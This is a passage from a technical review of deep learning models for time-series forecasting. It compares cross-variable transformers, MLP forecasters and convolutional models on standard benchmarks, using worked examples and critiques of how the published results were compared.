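Without instance normalisation, PatchTST does worse than DLinear on six of the eight datasets. Nie and colleagues call the effect of normalisation slight and attribute most of the improvement to patching and variable independence, which is fair for the gain over earlier transformers but not for the gain over DLinear. On ETTh2 at T = 720, Toner and Darlow's normalised linear regression scores 0.380 and PatchTST scores 0.379, so attention adds almost nothing there.

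Normalisation helps on Traffic here, but it made forecasts worse in tests by Berthelier and colleagues, perhaps because they used unseen series and measured error on unnormalised values.

### When another series is necessary

Forecasting each variable only from its own past can reduce accuracy when another variable leads it. Suppose a river gauge always shows the level that an upstream gauge showed three hours earlier. The upstream level has a variance of 1 and follows x_(t+1) = 0.9·x_t + noise. The best forecast of the downstream level h hours ahead, using only that gauge's past, is 0.9^h times its last value. A cross-variable model can instead copy the last three upstream readings for the first three hours and extrapolate from the latest one after that.

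| MSE for the downstream gauge | 1 hour ahead | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own past | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| With the upstream gauge | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Downstream history, however long, cannot replace the upstream readings, but their advantage is largest within the three-hour lead and then fades. Using the upstream gauge lowers the MSE, averaged over the whole horizon, by 33 per cent at T = 12, 3 per cent at T = 96 and 0.4 per cent at T = 720. A benchmark with long horizons can therefore show little benefit from cross-variable modelling even if one series determines another exactly. The benefit would be larger if the lead were several days or if the upstream series were itself predictable far ahead.

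### iTransformer: attention between whole series

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *iTransformer*, turned the usual arrangement round. Each series becomes one token, attention runs between series, and an MLP processes the time dimension:

h_c = Embed(x_c)

h_c ← h_c + Σ_j p_cj · v_j

h_c ← h_c + MLP(h_c)

x̂_c = Project(h_c)

The embedding turns the L past values of series c into D numbers. The sum runs over all C series, and the weights p_cj are computed from queries and keys as in standard attention. The model repeats the two middle steps in each layer and normalises after each step. Electricity has 321 series, so each attention head compares 321² = 103,041 pairs of series, however long the window is.

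The design needs no positional encoding because each time step has its own weights in the embedding. It also keeps simultaneous values of different series in separate tokens, which helps when one series lags another. In the river example, the upstream token contains the last three readings, and attention can pass them to the downstream token.

The tokens carry no label for their series, and all series share the same embedding and MLP, so the model must infer from each window which gauge is upstream. The advantage is that the number of series can change after training. When Liu, Hu and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the series and forecast all of them, its error generally rose less than that of variable-independent transformers.

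The original comparison gave every model a 96-step window. The table shows MSE averaged over four horizons. These range from 96 to 720 steps, except on PEMS, a set of Californian road-traffic datasets with readings every five minutes, where they range from 12 to 48 steps (one to four hours).

| | Variables | iTransformer | PatchTST | Crossformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS | Hundreds | 0.119 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.320 |
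| Traffic | 862 | 0.428 | 0.481 | 0.550 | 0.625 |
| Electricity | 321 | 0.178 | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.212 |
| Solar | 137 | 0.233 | 0.270 | 0.641 | 0.330 |
| Weather | 21 | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Exchange | 8 | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.940 | 0.354 |
| ETT (average of four) | 7 | 0.383 | 0.381 | 0.685 | 0.442 |

iTransformer did best on the datasets with many series and had no clear advantage over PatchTST on those with few. Its largest lead over PatchTST was on PEMS, which fits the river example, since congestion takes time to spread between sensors and the horizons are short.

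These 2023 results don't establish that attention between series is better in general. With a 336-step window, PatchTST's average error is 0.162 on Electricity and 0.396 on Traffic, lower than iTransformer's with a 96-step window. iTransformer also improves with longer windows, so a fair ranking requires tuning the window length for both models. Much of iTransformer's accuracy comes from its per-series MLP, since removing attention raised its error on Traffic only from 0.428 to 0.461.

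Liu, Hu and colleagues also inverted four other transformer variants, and the error fell each time. The benefit extends beyond transformers. The 2025 paper *Data Augmentation in Time Series Forecasting through Inverted Framework* reports that inverted versions of a transformer, an MLP and the state-space model Mamba all beat their originals on three benchmarks. This is stronger evidence for changing what each token represents than for using attention.

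### Crossformer: two stages of attention

A whole-series token compresses the entire window into one vector. Zhang and Yan (2023), in *Crossformer*, keep separate tokens for each segment of each series. With L = 336 and segments of 16 steps, Electricity has 21 × 321 = 6,741 tokens, and full attention between them would compare 45 million pairs. Crossformer divides the work into two stages:

1. Across time, each segment attends to the other segments of its own series. This takes 321 × 21² = 141,561 comparisons.
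2. Across variables, series exchange information at each of the 21 segment positions, through a small set of learned vectors called routers. The routers first collect information from all series and then distribute it back. With ten routers, this takes 21 × 2 × 10 × 321 = 134,820 comparisons.

Higher layers merge neighbouring segments, and the decoder combines forecasts from several of the resulting time scales. *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer* (2025) applies the two-stage design to drilling data, where full attention over both time and variables would require too much computation for long windows.

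When attention across time and attention across variables are separate stages, a segment of one series can't attend directly to an earlier segment of another. If an upstream gauge leads a downstream one by two segments, the information must pass through both stages. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* gives this limitation as the motivation for UniTST, a later transformer that puts all patches of all series into one sequence and applies a single attention step to them.

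Zhang and Yan reported better results for Crossformer than for earlier models on six datasets, but it did poorly in the iTransformer comparison above. Liu, Hu and colleagues suggest that attention between segments from different series adds noise when events are not aligned in time. *Client* (2023), which proposes a rival cross-variable model, instead points to information lost in segmenting the series and to difficulty with trends. Crossformer's ranking also depends on the window length. In *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, Abdelmalak (2025) found it well ahead of the MLP model TimeMixer with 96 steps but behind it with 336.

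### TimeXer: series that only serve as inputs

Many applications need a forecast of only one series. *TimeXer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this series endogenous and the series that help predict it exogenous. For example, *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (2025) uses TimeXer to forecast the bitcoin price, with global liquidity as the exogenous series.

TimeXer cuts the target series into patches and adds one learned global token that summarises the whole series. It turns each exogenous series into a single token, as iTransformer does. In every layer, the patches and the global token first attend to one another through self-attention. The global token then attends to the exogenous tokens through cross-attention and passes this information to the patches in the next layer.

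A week of hourly prices in 24-hour patches is represented by 7 patch tokens and 1 global token, which require 64 comparisons. Each exogenous series adds one more. Because all exogenous information must reach the patches through one vector, its precise timing may be lost.

Older designs such as TiDE, an MLP model, join the processed covariates to the target's values before the encoder. *Temporal Window Smoothing of Exogenous Variables for Improved Time Series Prediction* (2025) criticizes both approaches for using the exogenous series as they are, including their noise. Its method first transforms these series using key patterns from the whole training set.

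### Why variable-independent models often win anyway

A cross-variable model can represent everything that a variable-independent one can, and more. Han and colleagues explain its frequent failures as a trade-off between capacity and robustness. For a linear model with shared weights W and series of equal variance, the best weights solve

(R_1 + … + R_C)·W = R′_1 + … + R′_C

R_c contains the correlations between time steps within the window of series c, and R′_c contains those between the window and the horizon. The channel-independent solution depends only on the sums of R_c and of R′_c over all series. The cross-variable solution depends on each series' own correlations and on those between each pair of series.

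Correlations change between the training and test periods, but the changes partly cancel when averaged. Han and colleagues measured the change as a sum of squared differences over all lags. The change in the average was about 20 times smaller than that of the most changeable series on ETTh2, 500 times smaller on Electricity and 8,000 times smaller on Traffic. They then split the test error into two parts:

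test error = (test error − lowest possible error) + lowest possible error

The term in brackets measures lack of robustness, and the other term measures lack of capacity. Fitting the weights to the test data itself gave an estimate of the lowest possible error. Cross-variable models always had the lower estimate, but they usually lost more in robustness than they gained in capacity.

Overfitting is another possible cause, besides drift. With 96 steps from each of 321 customers, the cross-variable linear model has 30,816 inputs but only about 18,400 hours of training data, so it can fit that data perfectly and would overfit even without drift. Its near-zero "lowest possible error" on such datasets is also weak evidence of useful links between series, because the test period is even shorter.

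The L/N estimate from the previous section puts the cross-variable model's extra error on ETTh1 at 672/8,640, or about 8 per cent. Its measured error at T = 96 was 33 per cent higher than that of the model that treats each variable separately. Drift could explain the difference, but overfitting could also account for more than 8 per cent, because the estimate assumes independent training examples and the training windows overlap.

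Experiments by Nie and colleagues also point to overfitting. On Weather, the version of PatchTST that mixes variables began to overfit after a few passes through the data, while the version that processes each variable separately kept improving. The separate version also needed less training data. Nie and colleagues suggest that it also benefits from giving each series its own attention weights. When a token merges all series, the series from a steady factory and an erratic household have to share the same weights.

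Han and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the data. Cross-variable linear models had lower errors than variable-independent ones on Weather, and on ILI at 24 weeks (2.343 against 2.847). Nie and colleagues likewise found that FEDformer did worse on ILI at every horizon when they made it variable-independent. Weather combines 21 physical measurements from the same place, so links between them are plausible. But the cross-variable linear model also gives each series its own weights, which alone might explain the gain when the series measure such different quantities.

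Han and colleagues' remedy keeps the cross-variable model but restricts it. They subtract each series' last value, forecast the remaining changes and penalise large weights. With the best penalty, this method beat variable-independent training in 12 of 15 comparisons at short horizons. These comparisons are biased towards the method, because the independent models had no last-value subtraction and the best penalty was the one with the lowest reported error.

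Some newer designs restrict where series can interact. *Enhancing Channel-Independent Time Series Forecasting via Cross-Variate Patch Embedding* (2025) lets series exchange information only while the model embeds the patches, and keeps all later layers variable-independent to limit overfitting. *Sensorformer* (2025) addresses delays between series by compressing the patches of all series into a global summary, then using attention to extract links across both time and variables. The model can therefore relate a patch to an earlier event in another series without comparing it with every other patch.

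## What does an MLP add to a linear model?

Transformers such as PatchTST and iTransformer contain small MLPs alongside attention, and some forecasting models consist of MLPs alone. An MLP can apply different weights to different input windows, which a linear model cannot do. On the standard datasets, this has improved forecasts by only a few per cent in most comparisons with a well-fitted linear model.

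### One nonlinear unit

An MLP with one hidden layer computes

h = φ(W₁·x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂·h + b₂

Each number in h is the output of a hidden unit. The activation function φ makes the model nonlinear; without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a customer's electricity use tends to persist when it is low but to fall back when it exceeds 12 kilowatt-hours. One ReLU unit is enough to express this:

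x̂ = x_L − 0.5·max(0, x_L − 12)

| Last value | 8 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the ReLU unit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Forecast | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Each extra kilowatt-hour raises the forecast by 1 below 12 kilowatt-hours and by only 0.5 above that. A linear model would have to use the same slope in both ranges. A network with many ReLU units divides the possible input windows into regions and applies a different linear rule in each.

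The first term of the formula, x_L, bypasses the hidden unit. Such a bypass is a residual connection, and most MLP forecasters have them.

### N-BEATS and N-HiTS: forecasting in layers

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a deep forecaster from blocks of fully connected layers. It is variable-independent and works as follows:

1. Four ReLU layers turn the block's input into two lists of coefficients.
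2. The first list gives the weights of a set of curves over the past. Their sum, the backcast, is the part of the input that the block explains.
3. The second list does the same for the future and gives the block's partial forecast.
4. The next block receives the input minus the backcast.
5. The final forecast is the sum of all partial forecasts.

The generic version learns the curves from data. The interpretable version fixes them, using low-degree polynomials for the trend in the first blocks and sines and cosines for the seasonal part in the later ones. For customer A's window of 10, 14, 12, 16, a trend block might produce the backcast 11.5, 12.5, 13.5, 14.5 and the forecast 15.5, 16.5. The seasonal block then receives the remainder, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5, and forecasts −1.5, 1.5. The two forecasts add up to the correct values, 14 and 18. Only the step that calculates the curves' coefficients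 is nonlinear.

Oreshkin and colleagues tested N-BEATS on the M4 competition, which has 100,000 mostly economic and business series and horizons of 6 to 48 steps. The competition's score averages two relative errors and equals 1 for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. An ensemble of 180 N-BEATS models scored 0.795, against 0.821 for the competition's winner. Their ablation used ensembles of 18 generic models:

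| Version | M4 score |
|---|---|
| Full N-BEATS | 0.803 |
| Forecast from the last block only | 0.811 |
| Every block receives the original window | 0.822 |
| Plain deep network, with neither subtraction nor partial forecasts | 1.030 |

The plain network did worse than the naive forecast, so nonlinear layers alone were of little use here. Very deep networks without residual connections are hard to train, which probably explains most of that failure. The subtraction improved the score much less, from 0.822 to 0.803.

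*N-HiTS* (Challu, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) adapted the design to long horizons. Each block shortens its input by max-pooling over every k neighbouring values. Its MLP then forecasts a few points of the horizon, and straight lines fill the gaps. With one point per 24 steps, for example, a block needs 30 outputs for a 720-step horizon. The first blocks use the coarsest resolution, and later blocks add finer detail. The built-in assumption is that most of a distant forecast is smooth.

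The ablation gives the average MSE over five datasets:

| | T = 96 | T = 720 |
|---|---|---|
| N-HiTS | 0.195 | 0.484 |
| Interpolation only | 0.196 | 0.498 |
| Pooling only | 0.192 | 0.518 |
| Neither (generic N-BEATS) | 0.196 | 0.548 |
| Interpretable N-BEATS | 0.209 | 0.794 |

The two additions make no difference at 96 steps but lower the error by 12 per cent at 720. The fixed polynomials and waves, which barely reduce accuracy on M4's short horizons, do badly at 720 steps.

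N-HiTS had an average MSE 16 per cent below that of the best earlier model in its comparison, but the comparison included no one-layer linear model, only more complex ones such as FEDformer. DLinear's published MSEs at T = 720 are lower than those of N-HiTS on all five datasets with that horizon, including Electricity (0.203 against 0.243) and Traffic (0.466 against 0.539). Part of the gap may arise because Challu and colleagues trained N-HiTS to minimise absolute error, while DLinear was trained to minimise squared error. Still, the N-HiTS results show that pooling and interpolation improve an MLP, but they don't show that an MLP improves on a linear model.

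### TiDE and TSMixer: starting from a linear model

Two designs from 2023 add nonlinear layers to a linear forecaster. Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE*, wanted a model that could also use covariates. TiDE is variable-independent with global parameters, and has five steps:

1. A small MLP compresses the covariates of each past and future time step into a few numbers.
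2. The encoder, a stack of MLPs, combines these with the past values and any fixed attributes of the series, such as a product's category.
3. The decoder, another stack, produces a short vector for each future step.
4. A last small MLP combines each vector with the covariates of the same future step, so a known holiday can directly affect that day's forecast.
5. The model adds a linear forecast computed from the look-back window.

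TiDE has a linear residual connection around its nonlinear part, so it is a linear model if the nonlinear part outputs zero. Removing all residual connections, including this one, raised the MSE on Electricity by 3 to 7 per cent at horizons from 96 to 336 and left it unchanged at 720.

Das and colleagues state that TiDE beats DLinear in every setting except one tie, but in their table TiDE has lower error in 24 of 28 settings, ties in three and loses in one (0.306 against DLinear's 0.299 on ETTm1 at T = 96). They also gave TiDE a 720-step window and copied DLinear's scores from its original paper, which used a 336-step window, so nonlinearity isn't the only possible reason for the gains.

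*TSMixer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct test. The model alternates between time mixing and feature mixing. Time mixing applies a linear layer and an activation function to each series, with the same weights for all series. Feature mixing applies a two-layer MLP across the variables at each time step, with the same weights for all steps. Both operations have residual connections, and a final linear layer maps the L input steps to the forecast horizon. On Electricity with L = 512, a time-mixing layer has 262,144 weights, whereas a single layer connecting every value of every customer to every other would have 27 billion.

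Chen and colleagues also trained a version with time mixing only, which differs from a linear model mainly in its stacked nonlinear layers. The table compares both versions with their linear model, all with L = 512. It also includes TiDE and the better of the two closed-form regressions in Toner and Darlow's study.

| MSE | Closed-form regression | Linear | Time mixing only | TSMixer | TiDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
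| ETTh1, T = 96 | 0.375 | 0.368 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.375 |
| Electricity, T = 96 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| Traffic, T = 96 | 0.385 | 0.395 | 0.370 | 0.376 | 0.336 |
| ETTh2, T = 720 | 0.380 | 0.795 | 0.437 | 0.445 | 0.419 |

TSMixer's MSE is 6.8 per cent lower than Linear's on average over seven datasets. This difference overstates the value of nonlinearity because TSMixer has instance normalisation and Linear does not. Linear's error of 0.795 on ETTh2 is typical of linear models without it, and normalised regression does better than all three MLPs on that dataset. Time mixing reduces the regression's error by about 4 per cent on ETTh1 and Traffic, and by less than 1 per cent on Electricity. The largest gain over Linear outside the ETT data is on Weather, where the MSE at T = 96 falls from 0.170 to 0.145, but that comparison does not include a tuned linear model.

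TiDE's error on Traffic is 13 per cent lower than the regression's. TiDE takes calendar covariates for both past and future as inputs, which the other models in the table do not. Das and colleagues did not run TiDE on Traffic without these covariates, so it is unknown how much the covariates contribute to the lower error.

Feature mixing adds nothing on these benchmarks. Time mixing alone has a slightly lower average error than the full TSMixer.

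### What covariates contribute

Both teams also used the M5 competition, where the task is to forecast 28 days of sales for 30,490 product series at Walmart. The series come with prices, promotions, calendar events and store information. The score is a weighted, scaled squared error, and lower is better.

| Model | Inputs besides past sales | M5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 0.983 |
| PatchTST | None | 0.976 |
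| TSMixer, time mixing only | None | 0.960 |
| TSMixer | Past covariates | 0.737 |
| TSMixer, extended | Past, future and fixed covariates | 0.640 |
| TiDE | Dates only | 0.637 |
| TiDE | All covariates | 0.611 |

Replacing the linear model with an MLP lowers the error by about 2 per cent, which is within the variation between training runs. Extra inputs lower it by a quarter to a third. Each M5 series has a single sales variable, and the extra inputs are covariates such as price. The drop from 0.960 to 0.737, which Chen and colleagues describe as a benefit of cross-variable information, is therefore not evidence that one product's sales help to forecast another's.

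An MLP should be able to use covariates better than a linear model, which adds the same amount for a promotion whether a product sells two units a day or 200. A nonlinear model can make the effect depend on recent sales or the type of store. However, neither team tested a linear model with covariates, so the M5 results show that covariates help, but not how much of the benefit depends on nonlinearity.

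Adding external inputs also improved N-BEATS's electricity price forecasts by nearly 20 per cent, according to *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021).

### TimeMixer and XLinear: newer designs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TimeMixer*, process the same window at several resolutions. Averaging neighbouring pairs of values shortens a 96-step window to 48, then 24, then 12 steps. TimeMixer splits each version into a trend and a seasonal part with Autoformer's moving average, and treats the two differently:

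- Seasonal information passes from fine to coarse, because short cycles build up into longer ones, as seven daily cycles make up a week.
- Trend information passes from coarse to fine, because the detail in the fine series would only obscure the trend.

Each transfer uses two linear layers with a GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU, between them. After several rounds of mixing, a separate linear layer for each resolution forecasts the whole horizon, and the model adds the forecasts. The averaging, the splitting and the final layers are all linear over time, so the nonlinearity is in the mixing.

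Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *XLinear*, use MLPs as gates. Despite its name, XLinear is nonlinear. It turns each series into a vector z and computes

z′ = σ(W₂·ReLU(W₁·z)) ⊙ z

The sigmoid function σ turns each output of the MLP into a gate value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies it by the matching entry of z. A gate value of 0.1, for example, reduces a feature to a tenth of its size. XLinear applies one gate over time and a second across variables. As in TimeXer, a learned global token for each target series carries information from the other variables. A linear layer then produces the forecast.

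The table shows the MSE averaged over horizons from 96 to 720.

| | DLinear, L = 96 | TimeMixer, L = 96 | XLinear, L = 96 | DLinear, L = 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.212 | 0.182 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
| Traffic | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.434 |
| Weather | 0.265 | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.246 |
| ETTh1 | 0.456 | 0.447 | 0.425 | 0.423 |

With a 96-step window, the MLPs are clearly better than DLinear. But a longer window improves DLinear by about as much, and puts it slightly ahead of XLinear on three of the four datasets. The MLPs' advantage on short windows may come from recognising a weekend by its shape and adjusting the next day's forecast, without needing a full week of data.

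Window length matters for MLPs too. On Traffic at T = 336, TiDE has an MSE of 0.762 with a 96-step window in XLinear's comparison, while Das and colleagues reported 0.355 with 720 steps. These are separate studies, so the window may not explain the whole gap.

With L = 512, XLinear had a lower MSE than both TSMixer and PatchTST in 14 of 16 settings on ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and Weather. Its MSE of 0.357 on ETTh1 at T = 96 equals the best result for linear models with Root Purge, the regularisation method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues. On ETTm1, XLinear's MSE is modestly lower, at 0.280 against 0.292. The tuning of the linear models used test errors.

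XLinear's lead over other neural models is also small enough for tuning to matter. Chen, Jin and colleagues chose its learning rate and batch size for each dataset, used a single random seed and took most competing scores from earlier papers. The choice of training loss alone can make as much difference. When Yue and colleagues replaced vLinear's loss with a more conventional one of the same type, the model's average MSE on Electricity rose from 0.153 to 0.168.

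In XLinear's ablations, removing the global tokens raised the MSE at T = 96 from 0.149 to 0.175 on Weather, but only from 0.369 to 0.370 on ETTh1. Most of the activation functions tested in place of the sigmoid did slightly worse. None of the ablations removed the gates, so they don't measure how much XLinear's main nonlinear component contributes.

### Many series and changes of behaviour

The number of series in a dataset doesn't by itself predict how much a nonlinear model gains over a linear one. More series give the nonlinear model more data and variety to learn from, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Time mixing improves on the linear model by 6 per cent on Traffic (862 series) and 2 per cent on Electricity (321 series), but not reliably on M5 (over 30,000 series).

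In theory, the clearest case for nonlinearity is a series whose behaviour can change. Take the earlier example in which the weight on the last value is 0.9 for half of the series and −0.9 for the other half. The best forecast from a window is

x̂_(t+1) = 0.9·tanh(0.9·S)·x_t

where S is the sum of the products of neighbouring values in the window. If neighbours usually have the same sign, S is large and positive, the tanh is close to 1 and the forecast is about 0.9·x_t. If their signs usually alternate, the tanh is close to −1 and the forecast is about −0.9·x_t. An MLP can approximate this formula. For a series that switches between the two rules, it would also have to give recent products more weight.

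None of these papers' ablations tests such a switch. Chen and colleagues prove that a linear model's error is limited when a series consists of a cycle and a smooth trend, but they leave volatile series that have neither to future work. An improvement in a few unusual weeks would also barely change the standard scores, because they average over the whole test period.

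## How do convolutional models read a long history?

TSMixer's time-mixing layers have a separate weight for every pair of time steps. A convolutional model instead applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every point in the series. It has far fewer weights to learn, but a short filter covers only a few steps, so the model needs a way to connect events days or weeks apart. Different models space out the filter's weights, split the series into sparser ones, fold the series into a two-dimensional table, or lengthen the filter.

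### One filter for every time step

A one-dimensional convolution with a kernel (filter) of k weights computes

y_t = w_0·x_t + w_1·x_(t−1) + … + w_(k−1)·x_(t−k+1)

The kernel (1, −1) turns customer A's window of 10, 14, 12, 16 into the hourly changes 4, −2, 4. A convolutional layer applies many kernels this way, and a nonlinear function usually follows. An output's receptive field is the range of input steps that can influence it, which is two steps here.

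A convolution is a linear layer in which each row of the weight table repeats the row above, shifted by one step. An unrestricted layer from 336 steps to 336 steps has 112,896 weights, while a convolution with kernel size 3 has three. Sharing weights this way is appropriate when a local pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs in the window. It works well for a pattern such as a machine starting up, which can happen at any hour, because the filter learns from every occurrence. Exchange rates are a poor fit because the latest value matters far more than the others, and a shared filter treats them alike. SCINet and ModernTCN, two of the models below, compensate with a final linear layer that has separate weights for each position.

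### Dilation: leaving gaps in the filter

A stack of n ordinary layers covers 1 + n(k − 1) steps, so it takes 168 layers with k = 3 to cover a 336-step window. A dilated convolution spaces its weights d steps apart:

y_t = Σ_i w_i · x_(t−d·i), with i running from 0 to k − 1

With d = 2, the kernel (1, −1) compares each of customer A's last two values with the value one season (two hours) earlier, and gives 2 both times.

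Each layer reaches (k − 1)·d steps further back than the layer below it. If d doubles from layer to layer, the dilations 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) add up to 2^n − 1, so

receptive field = 1 + (k − 1)(2^n − 1)

With a kernel size of 3 and dilation that doubles at each layer, seven layers cover 255 steps and eight cover 511, so a 336-step window needs eight. LogTrans's attention mask uses the same doubling, but attention computes its weights from each input, while a convolution's weights stay fixed after training.

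Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, described a standard version, the temporal convolutional network (TCN). Each TCN block has two convolutions with the same dilation, two ReLUs and a residual connection. *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives a receptive-field formula that counts only one convolution per block. With both convolutions counted, seven blocks cover 509 steps, which is enough for a 336-step window.

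Bai and colleagues found that the TCN outperformed recurrent networks on a range of tasks, including some that required long memory, but the tasks did not include long-horizon forecasting. They also warned that a TCN may do poorly when it is transferred to a task that needs a longer history than its receptive field covers.

The TCN is causal, meaning each output depends only on the current and earlier steps. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *SCINet* that a direct forecaster doesn't need this restriction, because every value in the look-back window is already known. Removing the restriction lowered the TCN's error by 1 to 10 per cent in each of their 16 short-term tests.

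They also tested the TCN at longer horizons on three ETT datasets. Although it is an older design, it had a lower MSE than Informer, one of the best-known early transformers, in 14 of 15 settings. At T = 720 on ETTh1, however, its MSE was 0.944, while Zeng and colleagues reported 0.515 for the one-layer Linear model in their own tests.

### SCINet: splitting into even and odd steps

Liu, Zeng and colleagues criticise the TCN for sharing one filter across each layer, which they say tends to extract average features. Their model, SCINet, first separates the even-numbered steps from the odd-numbered ones. Customer A's window splits into (10, 12) and (14, 16). Because the toy example's season lasts two hours, each half contains a single phase of the cycle and rises by 2.

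SCINet processes the halves with different filters and lets them exchange information:

odd* = odd ⊙ exp(φ(even))

even* = even ⊙ exp(ψ(odd))

odd′ = odd* ± ρ(even*)

even′ = even* ± η(odd*)

The functions φ, ψ, ρ and η are small convolutional networks, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first two lines use each half to scale the other, and the last two add or subtract features. The model then splits each half again. After three splits, neighbouring values in a sub-series are eight hours apart, so a filter of width 3 spans 17 hours. Finally, SCINet puts the steps back in their original order, adds the original series and computes the forecast with a fully connected layer.

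Applying a filter to a sub-series whose values are eight hours apart is equivalent to a convolution with a dilation of 8. SCINet therefore reaches further back in the same way as the TCN, but shares each filter among fewer time steps. In ablations on ETTh1 and a road-traffic dataset, forcing the parts of a block to share weights made forecasts worse, which supports the criticism of the TCN.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that SCINet reduces MSE by an average of 39.89 per cent relative to transformers on Exchange, Electricity and Traffic. The 12 reductions in their table average only 29.9 per cent, and most of that comes from Exchange, where SCINet's average MSE was 0.218. Luo and Wang (2024) later reported an average of 0.435 for SCINet on Exchange in *ModernTCN*, twice as high, although they tried several window lengths and kept the best result. On Electricity and Traffic, SCINet's averages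 in the two papers differ by no more than about 2 per cent.

### TimesNet: folding the series into a table

*TimesNet* (2022) places distant but related values next to each other. For a series of N steps, it works as follows:

1. Use a Fourier transform to find the few strongest frequencies.
2. Convert each frequency index f into a period p = ⌈N/f⌉, rounding up.
3. Cut the series into rows of p steps, one below the other, and fill any gap at the end with zeros.
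4. Apply two-dimensional convolutions to each table.
5. Unfold the tables and average them, giving more weight to stronger frequencies.

When each row of the table holds one day of hourly values, adjacent columns are one hour apart and adjacent rows are one day apart. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, but it combines values from a span of 51 hours.

Suppose a customer's hourly use is 6 − 4·cos(2πt/24), lowest at midnight and highest at noon. A 72-hour series contains three full cycles, so f = 3 and p = 24, and every row is the same. A 56-hour series contains 2.33 cycles, so its strongest frequency index is 2, which gives a period of 28 hours instead of 24.

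| Position in the row | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of 24: every row | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Rows of 28: first row | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Rows of 28: second row | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

A vertical filter that subtracts each row from the next should give zero, because every day is identical. With rows of 28, it gives 2, 4, 2, −2, −4, −2, a false change from one day to the next. The same error can occur with a weekly cycle in a 720-hour series. The cycle repeats 4.29 times, so f = 4 and p = 180 instead of 168. Each row then starts 12 hours later in the week than the row above, which places noon below midnight.

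If the error is the same for every window, training can partly correct for it, since a wide enough filter can learn to compare values diagonally. A drifting period is harder to correct for. If a machine's cycle lengthens from 24 to 26 hours halfway through the window, rows of 24 hours fit the first half but slip by two hours per row in the second, and no single row length fits both. Noise can also change which frequencies are strongest from one window to the next, so the same filters are applied to tables that are arranged differently.

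Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting as Rendering*, avoid this last problem by having the user set the period from knowledge of the data. They also object that folding puts the last hour of one day and the first hour of the next at opposite edges of the table, where an ordinary two-dimensional filter can't connect them directly. Their model joins the end of each row to the start of the next. Nematirad, Pahwa and Natarajan (2025), in *Times2D*, keep the folding but add two-dimensional maps of the series' first and second derivatives to capture sharp changes and turning points.

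TimesNet's original results used a 96-step window. Its average MSE on Electricity was 0.192, 9 per cent below DLinear's 0.212 with the same window. The two were almost equal on Traffic (0.620 against 0.625) and ETTh1 (0.458 against 0.456). With a 336-step window, DLinear beats all three of these TimesNet scores, as it does the scores of other models tested on short windows.

### MICN and ModernTCN: longer filters

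A filter can also be long enough to cover most or all of the series. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) notes that multiplying a series' frequencies by learned weights is equivalent to a convolution with a filter as long as the series. FEDformer's frequency filter is therefore closely related to a convolution. State-space models, the next family, can also run as long convolutions.

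*TimeSynth* (2026) describes MICN as having several branches, each with two convolutions. The first extracts local features and shortens the series, and the second, called "isometric", captures global relations. The isometric filter is as long as the shortened series, so it can relate any two parts of the window in one layer.

Luo and Wang argue that older convolutional models fell behind because their effective receptive fields were too small. A model's effective receptive field is the range of inputs that noticeably affect an output, which can be much narrower than the range that could affect it. In the eight-layer dilated network above, for example, seven paths through the layers lead back to the value 24 steps ago, but only one leads to the oldest value. In a stack of ordinary convolutions, the effective receptive field grows in proportion to the kernel length times the square root of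 the number of layers, so doubling it takes a kernel twice as long or four times as many layers.

ModernTCN therefore uses a kernel of 51. It normalises each window with RevIN and cuts each series into patches of 8 steps, each starting 4 steps after the one before, so the kernel spans 208 time steps. Each block has three parts:

- A convolution over time, with a separate kernel for every feature of every series.
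- A small MLP that combines the features of one series.
- A second small MLP that combines the series, one feature at a time.

During training, ModernTCN runs a kernel of size 5 in parallel with the large one to make the large one easier to train, then merges the two. After the convolutions, a linear layer computes the forecast from all patches. The model shares weights over time but has separate parameters for each series. On Electricity, with 64 features for each of the 321 customers, the large kernels alone have about a million weights.

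Luo and Wang tested three kernel sizes. The table gives the average MSE over four horizons.

| Kernel size | 3 | 31 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| ILI | 1.775 | 1.601 | 1.440 |

Enlarging the kernel from 3 to 51 improves results by only 3 per cent on ETTh1 and 8 per cent on Electricity. One reason the gains are small is that the final linear layer has access to the whole window whatever the kernel size. The gain on ILI is larger but less reliable, because results on that small dataset also vary widely with other settings.

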